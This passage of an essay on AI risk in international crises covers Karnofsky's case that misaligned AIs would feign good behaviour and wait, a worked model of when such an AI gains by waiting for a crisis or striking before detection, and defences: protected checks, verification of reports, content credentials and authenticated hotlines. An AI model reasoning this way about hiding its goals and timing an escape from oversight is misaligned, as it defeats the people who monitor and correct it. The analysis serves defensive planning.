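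Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count disasters. The usual databases include events based on how many people they killed or affected. A storm of the same strength kills more people in a poor, badly governed country, which is also more likely to have a civil war, so a careless comparison can make the storm look like the cause of the war.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 struck two countries with separatist wars. In Aceh, Indonesia, the rebels and the government signed a peace agreement within eight months. In Sri Lanka, the two sides quarrelled over who would distribute the aid, and full-scale war had resumed by 2006. A disaster can weaken a government, but it can also kill rebels and make their supporters want help more than fighting. An AI whose computers were far from the disaster could exploit the government's weakness without suffering those losses, so evidence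 from human wars may understate how much a disaster could help it.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* why misaligned systems might wait. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overpower humanity, and argues in *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* that they might. A company that had trained such a system could use the computing power from training to run several hundred million copies for a year. Businesses would use the copies across the economy, perhaps including for work with robots and weapons.

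If the AIs rebelled early, people could shut down or attack the few places that held most of the servers. So Karnofsky expects them to be "mostly behaving themselves" while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and to act together once they have a real chance. He compares them to a population that waits for an opportunity to defeat its government instead of making small, doomed attacks on it. He expects a few AIs to cause trouble earlier, but not enough to make people stop using AI.

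The opportunity he has in mind comes mainly from the AIs' own growing strength. A human emergency would matter most to a system that was already nearly strong enough. The comparison with revolutions also supports his argument less than it seems to, because rebels often misjudge their moment, as the Hungarians did in 1956. AIs with private information about one another might judge better, but they would have to agree on a moment without anybody noticing.

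The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took whatever access seemed useful for the test in front of them, without waiting. Such incidents are compatible with Karnofsky's account, but also with the simpler one that today's systems have no long-term plans. Good behaviour doesn't help to tell the two accounts apart either, because a patient misaligned system and an honest one would both behave well in quiet times. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean because he was good at hiding his drug use.

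An AI that is waiting for a crisis might not have to behave perfectly in the meantime. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models foreign agents who hold back so that the host government is less likely to discover them, and a government that intervenes only when the spying passes a threshold both sides tacitly accept. Developers who routinely excuse an AI's small violations may be setting a similar threshold.

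### What waiting is worth

All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a misaligned AI has one attempt, which would succeed with chance 0.20 today and 0.35 in a crisis. (In the calculation about provoking a war, 0.20 was the value of staying quiet. Here it is the value of acting at once.) Suitable crises arrive at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.3 a year, and people discover what the AI is really like at a rate $\delta$ of 0.1 a year. If the AI waits, it gets its chance only if a crisis comes before discovery, so waiting is worth

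$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\delta} \times 0.35 = \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1} \times 0.35 = 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.26$$

That beats the 0.20 from acting at once, so the AI waits. If the discovery rate is 0.6 a year, a crisis comes first a third of the time and waiting is worth about 0.12, so the AI does better to act at once. The two choices are equally good when the discovery rate is 0.225 a year.

Routine replacement has the same effect as discovery if the AI can't pass its goals to its successor. A developer that retired its models at a rate of 0.5 a year would raise $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.6 without finding anything wrong. If people's trust in the AI kept growing, as with Agent-4, the AI would have a reason to wait even if no crisis ever came.

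In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) give a fuller model of an attacker who has a secret way into a target's computers. Each year a die roll sets the stakes, from 1 to 6. Persistence is the chance that the way in will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone, and Stealth is the chance that it will still work if the attacker uses it. In their example, a reward next year is worth 0.9 of the same reward now, and Stealth is half of Persistence. If Persistence is 0.1, the attacker should strike on any roll. If it is 0.8, the attacker should wait for a three or better. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that rare events matter far more than common ones, the attacker should wait for a four or better. Low Stealth also favours patience. An AI that tried to escape its developer's control would probably reveal itself, so its Stealth would be close to zero.

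States don't always follow this advice. Axelrod and Iliev's own example is China's halt to exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China could probably have kept that threat in reserve for years, but after it halted exports, other countries invested in their own supplies. An AI might be just as impatient, or might misjudge how likely people are to discover it.

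### What faster detection does

Raising the discovery rate from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the AI's chance of success only from 0.26 to 0.20, because once the rate passes 0.225, the AI stops waiting and acts immediately. Increases beyond 0.225 don't help unless the defenders also make an immediate move less likely to succeed. If they halved that chance to 0.10, the AI would go back to waiting, even at a discovery rate of 0.6. Its chance of success would then be 0.12, and the defenders would catch it before a crisis came two times in three.

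This suggests that a developer planning to install a much better detector should first limit what its systems can reach, because a misaligned system has the most reason to hurry in the weeks before the detector arrives. Keeping the plan from the system would also help, though that is hard if the system writes the company's software.

Defenders can also remove the advantage of a crisis by making their checks work as well in an emergency as on an ordinary day. The 0.35 would then fall to 0.20, and waiting would never beat acting at once. Defenders would not see the benefit in quiet years. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake, since the attacker may be saving its resources.

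### Checks to keep running

Crises also make people more careful. After the 2020 cyberattacks, the World Health Organization moved the affected systems to more secure authentication, according to ITPro's *The World Health Organization sees a fivefold increase in cyberattacks*. Armed forces go on alert in a war, and an emergency caused by another AI system would make many companies inspect their own. If only half of all crises helped the AI and it could tell which, useful ones would arrive at 0.15 a year, and waiting would be worth 0.21, barely more than acting at once. But people usually become more careful about the subject of the crisis. For example, a war puts radar operators on alert but may leave the team that audits an AI model short of staff.

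The FBI and CISA advise organisations to keep monitoring their networks through holidays, with security staff on call. That advice is about ransomware, but most of it also suits a developer or government agency that relies on AI in a crisis. Some checks should continue whatever else is happening:

- **Records of what AI systems do.** Systems should not be able to alter them, and staff should keep them until well after the crisis. Sophos found that missing records often hampered its investigations, partly because some firewalls kept theirs for only seven days, or even one.
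- **A person on call to answer alerts.** That person should have no other duties in the crisis.
- **Audits of administrator accounts.** Emergencies are when people hand out passwords and forget to cancel them.
- **Human approval of new access for an AI.** Emergency access should end on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.
- **Scheduled tests, retraining and shutdowns.** In the river story, the company's postponed retraining is all the AI needed.
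- **Offline backups and a way to switch the system off.** Staff should have practised using both before the crisis.

CISA's *Reminder for Critical Infrastructure to Stay Vigilant Against Threats During Holidays* (2021) also recommends that a response plan list the people to contact. The list of protected checks has to be short because officials will drop some procedures in a war, and it is better to decide in advance which ones they may drop.

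## Checking an alarming report before acting on it

Records and audits mostly help people catch a misaligned system after it has acted, but a government may face an alarming report long before anyone catches the system. Its crisis staff, the officials who sort such reports for a leader in an emergency, will rarely have time to prove the report true or false, but they can work out how much it should change their minds.

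### What one warning is worth

Suppose that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 1,000. A warning source, say a radar station, detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one. After one warning, the chance of an attack is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

The station is good, but quiet days outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so most of its warnings come on quiet days. If a second station of the same quality, working independently, also gives a warning, the chance rises to

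$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95^2}{0.001 \times 0.95^2 + 0.999 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.90$$

If the second report only repeats the first, perhaps because an ally has passed on the same radar's data, the chance of an attack stays at 9 per cent. Real sources are often partly independent. If whatever fooled the first station had a 50 per cent chance of also fooling the second, the chance of an attack after two warnings would be only about 15 per cent.

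Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has faked both warnings on a quiet day cuts the probability of a real attack from 90 per cent to about 45. If a second station should have seen the attack but reports nothing, the probability after a single warning falls from 9 per cent to about 0.5.

The starting chance matters just as much. In a tense week, when the chance of an attack might be 5 per cent, a single warning raises it to 83 per cent, so a forger has reason to wait for such a week. The staff should write down their starting chance before they read the report, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose one that fits what they have read. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which re-examines the attack on Pearl Harbor, builds a fuller model in which the threat changes over time. Much of the model's mathematical difficulty comes from signals that depend on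 one another.

### The procedure, in order

1. Record exactly what is known and from whom. The staff should write down what somebody saw or heard, when, and who it was, and keep this apart from what anybody thinks it means. Errors creep in as people retell the report. A missile of Russian make becomes a Russian missile, and then a Russian attack. The sign to look for is a word in the latest summary that the first observer never used.

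2. Trace each report to its origin, and count origins instead of reports. Several agencies may be citing one another, as with the overlapping intercepts in 1964. Reports with a common origin often share a phrase or a misspelt place name, and nobody can name a second witness. It helps to ask each sender what they would still believe if the first report turned out to be false.

3. Ask which parts an AI produced or summarised, and get the original. In January 2026 somebody used AI to sharpen a grainy frame from a genuine video of a shooting in Minneapolis. The victim was holding a phone, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that some people who saw the AI version took it for a weapon. An AI summary can add a claim in the same way, as it did in the case of the Chinese ship, where an unnamed source quoted by Hindustan Times remarked that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The warning sign is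 a claim that has no matching line in the original, or an original that nobody can find. Two agencies that put the same material to the same model have one origin between them.

4. Seek evidence of a different kind. One forger can make two recordings almost as easily as one, but would find it much harder to add a seismic trace and a ward full of wounded people. Staff often go wrong here by looking only for support, and by explaining away whatever is missing, as the analysts did with the wall at Curveball's building. If every gap has its own excuse, they should lower their estimate.

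5. Ask who gains if people believe the report, including parties not at the table. A list with only the accused and the accuser on it is too short. It should include other states, factions at home and any AI system whose retraining or shutdown a war might delay. Since somebody gains from almost any crisis, the list is most useful for deciding which sources to recheck first, namely those that a party on it could have reached.

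6. Set how long the decision can wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* says that the timing of a warning has to balance a false alert against a missed one, allowing for the time that the planned response needs. The staff can therefore count back from the moment when waiting would start to do harm. The common mistake is to accept a deadline that came with the report, such as an attack "at dawn", which a forger would be sure to include. If nobody can say what another hour would cost, the deadline is probably not real.

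7. Choose a response that can be undone. At a 9 per cent chance of attack, striking first makes sense only if being caught unprepared would be more than ten times as bad as attacking an innocent country. Moving aircraft to other airfields costs little if the warning is false. However, the other side can see some of these steps and may answer them, so measures that protect people are better than measures that also prepare an attack. A plan that contains no order for standing down has failed this step.

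### Content credentials and detection tools

Technical tools can help with the third and fourth steps when the report includes a picture or a recording. Content credentials are signed records that a camera or an editing program attaches to a file. A checking tool can use them to show where the file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA (2025) describes the system as voluntary and uses "provenance" to mean the facts about a file's history.

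In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these records are. They describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid, while another approved tool showed it as invalid. The team also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence, and a decision to use force is at least as serious. Google and the standard's maintainers have since adopted some of their suggestions.

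Missing content credentials mean very little. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not stop someone from removing them completely, and hardly any pictures carry them to begin with. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by a news industry standards body, had found them in 15 of 6,845 images by July 2026.

Detection tools examine the picture itself to estimate whether AI made it. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 232 images and 173 videos from real political disputes on social media, most of them fake. The best commercial tool judged 93.5 per cent of the images correctly, while calling every image fake would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. On video the best commercial tool managed 77 per cent, worse than calling everything fake. Three detectors from an American military research programme got at most 23 per cent of the images right,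 probably because their developers had trained them on older kinds of fake. The commercial tests date from September 2025, and both the tools and the fakes have changed since.

When evidence is genuine, the danger is that a detection tool will call it fake. In a 2026 test, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gave five tools 15 authentic images each. One tool called six of them fake, another three and another one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. With so few images, a tool with a perfect score could still be wrong about as many as 18 per cent of genuine pictures. Hive rated a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café more than 95 per cent likely to be AI-made, according to iAfrica. Reuters verified the video by matching its background to older footage of the café. A mistaken score like this helps a guilty government dismiss genuine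 evidence as fake.

People may still be better than detection tools at spotting fake images. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) had two investigators with police experience try six free tools on 250 images. Tools that display traces of editing caught most fakes but also flagged many real pictures, while automatic classifiers missed many fakes but flagged few real pictures. The investigators' own judgement beat all six tools. Two people are a small sample, and the two kinds of tool were tested on different sets of images, but the result suggests that staff should treat a tool's score as one piece of evidence among several.

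Neither technology can show that a picture's caption is true. PolitiFact found a video of a 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, circulating as footage of the 2026 war with Iran. A good detector would have correctly classified it as real. A camera with perfect credentials at the staged attacks on Gleiwitz and the nearby customs post would have recorded real bodies in a real place on the correct date.

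### The missile that fell on Przewodów

On 15 November 2022 Russia fired around 100 missiles at Ukraine's energy network, and an explosion killed two workers at a grain-drying plant in Przewodów, a Polish village six kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, and The Kyiv Independent's *Polish investigation concludes Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* (2023) recalls the fear that the war would spread to the whole alliance. People established the missile's origin in stages:

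- **15 November, evening.** The Associated Press reported, on the word of one unnamed American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. President Zelensky also blamed Russia. The Polish government said only that the missile was Russian-made, and put some military units on higher readiness.
- **16 November.** The Polish president, Andrzej Duda, called the explosion an accident and said that Ukraine had most likely fired the missile in self-defence. NATO agreed, and the Associated Press withdrew its story. Zelensky still denied that the missile was Ukrainian.
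- **26 September 2023.** The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Polish experts had traced the missile to Ukrainian air defence.
- **28 September 2023.** Poland's justice minister confirmed this, calling the experts' opinion "unequivocal", according to The Moscow Times (2023).
- **2024.** Prosecutors suspended the investigation, blaming a lack of Ukrainian cooperation, as Amru, in *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*, reports.

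The first step helped most that evening. The missile was Russian-made, but that didn't show who had fired it, because both armies used the Soviet-designed S-300 air defence missile. The newspapers and broadcasters that repeated the Associated Press story all relied on the same source, which was wrong. By the next day the allies had a different kind of evidence, because a NATO aircraft over Poland had reportedly tracked the missile in flight.

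The fragments provided further evidence. Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023) reports that the experts put the missile's range at no more than 90 kilometres. Russia was too far away, and so was Belarus, at 150 kilometres. This argument depends on knowing the exact model, because other S-300 missiles can reach 195 kilometres, according to DW's *Soviet-era anti-aircraft system that misfired on Poland*.

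Nobody has produced evidence that Ukraine fired at Poland on purpose, though it had an obvious interest in the world blaming Russia. Poland also had time to check, since nothing suggested a second strike and the readiness order was easy to reverse. The government learned enough in less than a day not to retaliate, although the final proof took ten months.

A real Russian missile caused much less alarm. Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland still investigating fall of Russian missile near Bydgoszcz in December 2022* (2025) describes a Kh-55 cruise missile that Polish services tracked and then lost. The defence ministry did not report finding it until April 2023. Staff should therefore treat the lack of a sensor detection as evidence against an attack only if the sensor would normally have detected one.

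### A warning about a video nobody had seen

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the American government said that Russia was planning to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext. The State Department (2022) said one option was a propaganda video showing corpses and fake explosions. The Week's *U.S. details elaborate Russian plan to produce video of fake Ukrainian attack* reports that officials told newspapers the Russians had already found bodies and recruited actors to play mourners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) noted that the government had not published detailed information to support its claim. When a reporter at the State Department asked for evidence, the spokesman replied that the declassified statement was the evidence, and the reporter brought up Iraq.

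For an allied government, the Pentagon's statement, the State Department's statement and the newspaper stories counted as one source, the United States, which also had an interest in rallying its allies. But the allies could check part of the wider claim themselves, because commercial satellite images showed the troops on Ukraine's border. Believing the warning also didn't commit anyone to anything irreversible.

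Supporters of such disclosures argue that people who expect a fake are harder to fool, and that a plotter who has lost the element of surprise may give up. The described video never appeared, though the invasion went ahead. The warning may have worked, but it is also possible that the plan was only one of several options or that the intelligence was wrong.

The best evidence that the warning had some basis came later that month. Separatists backed by Russia showed a burnt-out car and bodies, and blamed a Ukrainian bomb. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, consulted experts who concluded that a pathologist had already cut open one of the skulls. Somebody had staged an attack with corpses, though it was not the elaborate film that officials had described. Few people outside Russia believed the separatists' story, but by then few people in the West trusted Russian claims,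 and nobody seems to have measured how much the warning contributed to the disbelief.

Disclosure would be harder to use against a misaligned AI. The Americans apparently had sources close to the Russian plan, but there may be no such sources for an AI's plan. An AI could also forge a warning, and a government that expected a staged massacre might dismiss a real one.

### When there are only minutes

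A nuclear warning seems to leave no time for seven steps. Digi24, a Romanian news outlet summarising a Foreign Affairs article, reports that American and Russian forces stand ready to launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles, so leaders would have only a few minutes to decide whether the attack was real. American law does not require the president to consult anyone first.

Staff can do much of the checking in peacetime, by finding out which sensors share software or data lines and how often each gives a false alarm. Knowing their instruments helped the officers in 1979 and Petrov reject false alarms in time.

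Even three independent warnings can leave a nuclear attack less likely than not, because the chance of one on an ordinary day is far below 1 in 1,000. If that chance is 1 in a million, two warnings of the quality used above raise it only to about 0.9 per cent, and a third raises it to about 46 per cent. Nobody knows the error rates for warnings that an enemy is preparing to strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that there are no real data on what reliably signals an imminent nuclear attack, and that a country getting ready to strike first may look much like one getting ready to respond. An AI system said to recognise such preparations has therefore had no real examples to learn from.

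The deadline is only a few minutes because an attack might destroy land-based missiles before they could be launched. A government with submarines at sea can wait until the first warheads explode and still retaliate, and by then it will know whether the attack was real. It could lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but it cannot call back a missile it has launched by mistake.

The objection is much stronger for a state with a few missiles at known sites and a hostile neighbour minutes away by missile. Its leaders may reasonably believe that waiting would leave them with nothing to fire. They would have to solve that problem before a crisis, by hiding their missiles or moving them often, so that no single warning forces a decision.

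## Confirming messages between rival leaders

A government that receives an alarming report can also ask the accused country about it. In the river story, one conversation between the two leaders might have shown each that the other was just as baffled. But a system that can imitate an enemy general can also imitate an enemy president, so the leaders would first need to know that they were really talking to each other.

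### What a message has to prove

The recipient of a message needs to know who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is current, and whether the sender speaks for the state. No single method can confirm all four.

A cryptographic signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether it was altered. The sender keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives the other side a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common method, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. A computer reduces the message to a short number that depends on every character in it, say 4. The sender works out $4^7 = 16{,}384$, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient works out $16^3 = 4{,}096$, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the short number computed from the message received. With real keys, which run to hundreds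 of digits, an altered message will almost certainly not match, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, although somebody might steal it.

A signature alone doesn't show when the sender signed. A forger could record a genuine message that troops are standing down and send it again a year later, just before an attack. To prevent this, the recipient can send a new random number, which the sender must include in the signed reply.

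Governments can also exchange secret codes in advance, usually through their embassies. A caller who reads out the next unused code shows that they have the list. But a forger can alter a message without seeing the list, even when the codes encrypt every character. Suppose the list tells the sender to add 5 to a digit and keep only the last digit of the sum, so that 3 becomes 8. A forger on the line who guesses that the original was 3 can add 6 to the 8 and send the last digit of that sum, 4. The recipient subtracts 5, counting the 4 as 14, and reads 9.

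A callback on a separate line tests whether the caller is where they claim to be. The recipient hangs up and rings a number they already had, so a forger would need to control that line too.

Officials who know their counterparts personally are the best judges of whether a sender speaks for the state. A valid key shows that a message came from the right machine, but the officer using it may be acting alone, as the Kwantung Army's plotters did in 1931. An ambassador who has dealt with a minister for years has some idea whether the president listens to that minister. But a familiar voice proves little now that anyone can clone it, and old jokes prove little if an AI system has read the two officials' emails.

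### The lines that exist

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. On 30 August 1963, the two governments opened a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. They chose text because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer in anger, while a written message gives staff exact wording to translate and time to think. Each side wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages with single-use tapes, which it delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. Operators tested the link every hour.

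Both governments used the link during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israel attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying towards it were going only to help. Two days later Kosygin threatened action, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. The American ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington, checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson then moved his fleet closer to Syria.

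The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents requires each country to tell the other at once about unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion, unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if any of these could create a risk of nuclear war. The clause on interference would fit a case of an AI tampering with a radar. But neither side can check that the other reports everything.

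The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union forbids warships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It also requires the two navies to exchange information about collisions through their attachés and to meet every year. Dangerous encounters became rarer afterwards, though relations between the two countries were also improving.

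Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which are staffed day and night. Most of the traffic is routine. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of nuclear-capable missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington through this channel half an hour before, and American officials confirmed they had received a short notice.

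India and Pakistan have had a telephone line between their directors of military operations since the 1970s, and the two offices normally talk every week. Rajiv Ghai, the Indian director, says that after India's first strikes on 7 May 2025 he tried to explain them on this line, and that the Pakistanis replied that a severe response was coming. On 10 May his Pakistani counterpart rang at 3.35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement within hours, but the ceasefire then held. President Trump says American mediation ended the fighting, which India denies. Whoever persuaded the two governments, the line let the directors agree an exact time with someone they already knew.

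### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, according to Lawfare. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get an answer from Chinese officials. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a military hotline because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the American House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the two countries agreed to restore the suspended hotline in November 2023 but have had only limited contact on it since.

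American officials often attribute such refusals to a Chinese view that a reliable line would make American patrols near China safer and so might encourage them. It is also hard to decide who should be on the line. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* notes that the United States has long avoided suggesting that China's defence minister is an appropriate counterpart for its own. The minister doesn't command China's forces, so even a call he answers may not reach anyone who can stop them.

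### Impostors who got through

On 28 November 2008, during the attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Dawn reported that staff had put him through without completing the usual checks, and that Pakistan's air force went on high alert for about a day. The Pakistani government replied that the caller ID had shown the Indian foreign ministry's number, but callers can fake that. If Zardari's staff had rung the ministry back, they would have exposed the hoax in minutes. A year later Dawn identified the caller as a militant with a mobile phone in a Pakistani prison. The hoax used no AI and didn't lead to war, but it caused more military movement than any known deepfake has.

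In June 2018 a comedian posing as Senator Bob Menendez got a call from President Trump aboard Air Force One. White House staff had called back on the number the comedian supplied. If they had used the Senate's own directory, they would have reached the real senator.

In September 2023 a Russian comedy duo spoke to Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, by pretending to be the head of the African Union's commission. She told them that everyone was tired of the war in Ukraine. A call to the commission to check would have stopped them, and an Italian diplomat who knew the real chairman might have too. Meloni's diplomatic adviser resigned after the duo published the recording.

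In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under a name that looked like Rubio's official email address, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voice messages. Signal was a plausible way for Rubio to get in touch, because he and other senior officials had discussed strikes on Yemen in a Signal group that March. The app's strong encryption meant the recipients could be confident that the messages came unaltered from that account, but not that the account was Rubio's, because anyone can choose any display name. Calling the State Department back or asking for a code exchanged in advance would have exposed the impostor. The State Department warned its embassies in July, and nobody is known to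 have been fooled.

None of the four impostors could have produced a government's signature, but nobody asked them for one. Heads of government make many calls outside the protected lines, and a misaligned AI would presumably target those calls.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements side by side. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement has nearly the same sentence but uses "AI". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use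 the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's foreign ministry, which said only that it respects the American wording.

They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry placed the talks under the two countries' trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The militaries meet separately. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) describes a meeting on 2 and 3 November at which officers discussed additional channels, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

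By 24 November neither government had announced that the AI channel was working. On 10 November Bessent was still describing an alert channel the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, identifies a dispute over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN.

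In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for alerts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. That seems hard to do through a channel that begins with trade officials.

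The July attack on Hugging Face shows why company reporting matters. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, an American duty officer could only have said that the government knew nothing about it, which would have been true but unhelpful.

Another understanding from the autumn summits has no agreed text, so an officer in a crisis could not quote it to the other side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In Chinese media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling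 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi in more general terms, as saying that AI should always remain under human control.

### What an authentic message cannot do

An authenticated message can still be false. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister told Kennedy in person that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. An honest leader may also pass on a forgery that has fooled his staff. And some genuine messages, such as the Zimmermann telegram, do more harm than forgeries.

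Authenticated denials are also weak evidence. After the explosion in the earlier example, A was about 21 per cent confident that B was peaceful. If an innocent B would deny blowing up the pumping station 99 per cent of the time and a guilty B 95 per cent of the time, a signed denial raises A's confidence only to 22 per cent. If B instead offers to let A's inspectors into the base from which the saboteurs supposedly came, which an innocent B would do 60 per cent of the time and a guilty B 5 per cent, A's confidence rises to about 76 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a hotline may help most when it carries an offer that a guilty sender would be reluctant to make.

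Authentication also fails if the AI is inside the channel, because a key will sign whatever the leader's computer presents to it. Suppose both leaders' offices use the same model to draft, translate and summarise. A president approves a mild sentence, but the system puts a harsher one into the signed text, then gives the other leader a summary that mentions only the threat. Every signature is still valid. The ambassador who checked one Russian word in 1967 would have caught a false translation, but only because he could read the original and chose to check it.

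The AI might also block the line, so that the other side hears nothing. An American official might easily take silence from Beijing for a refusal, because Beijing did not take some American calls in 2001, 2022 and 2023.

Finally, leaders may not want to be reassured. According to Ghai, Pakistan's officers heard India's explanation on 7 May and rejected it, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases three days later. A president who expects to lose office if he settles has a strong reason not to answer his rival's call.

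### Choices in designing a line

Text is still the better choice for the first message because it is easy to sign and leaves an exact record for translators. But it is slow, and an AI can draft it without anyone noticing. A live conversation between officers who talk every week is harder to fake, although voice cloning has made faking one easier. Using both text and a call takes a few minutes, which most crises allow, though a nuclear warning may not.

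Keeping AI out of the terminals, the translation and the final drafting would remove the easiest place to tamper with messages. Officials will object that machines translate faster and that good interpreters are scarce outside the main languages. They could let a machine translate first, provided that a person compares the result with the original before the leader reads it. These safeguards won't help if the leader's opinions already come from an AI adviser.

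A second route that shares no equipment with the first, such as an ambassador carrying a copy by hand, would force a forger to defeat both. But governments tend to close such routes when they need them. In April 2025, two weeks before their fighting began, India and Pakistan expelled each other's defence advisers and cut their embassy staffs.

Regular use helps officials learn each other's voices and tell a broken line from a refusal to answer. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow range of subjects, modelled on the two countries' maritime safety talks. That model is encouraging but imperfect, since Beijing called off those talks too in 2022. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also urge Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. The drawback is that junior officers will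 handle most of the traffic, and in a crisis they may not have the authority to speak for their governments. The line therefore needs a rule, tested in exercises, for bringing a leader onto it.

A low threshold for AI alerts would bring warnings early, while there was still time to check whether an outsider was at work. But it would also make companies and governments reveal their failures to a rival, and frequent trivial alerts would teach duty officers to ignore them. A high threshold would protect secrets but delay the warning until people had probably started blaming each other. I would start with a low threshold and limit each alert to what happened, when, and whether the sender has lost control of a system.

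Governments could also connect more countries. A Lawfare article describes a hypothetical case in which China learns that an AI from a third country's laboratory is behaving strangely and trying to reach critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington may have only minutes to respond together. In that case, as in the river story, the country that owns the system needs to be on the line. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and his colleagues work, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global crisis network. A wider network would cover more of the likely victims, but it would also add terminals that an AI could break into. Separate keys for every pair of countries would limit the damage from a single theft, though twenty countries would need 190 sets of keys.
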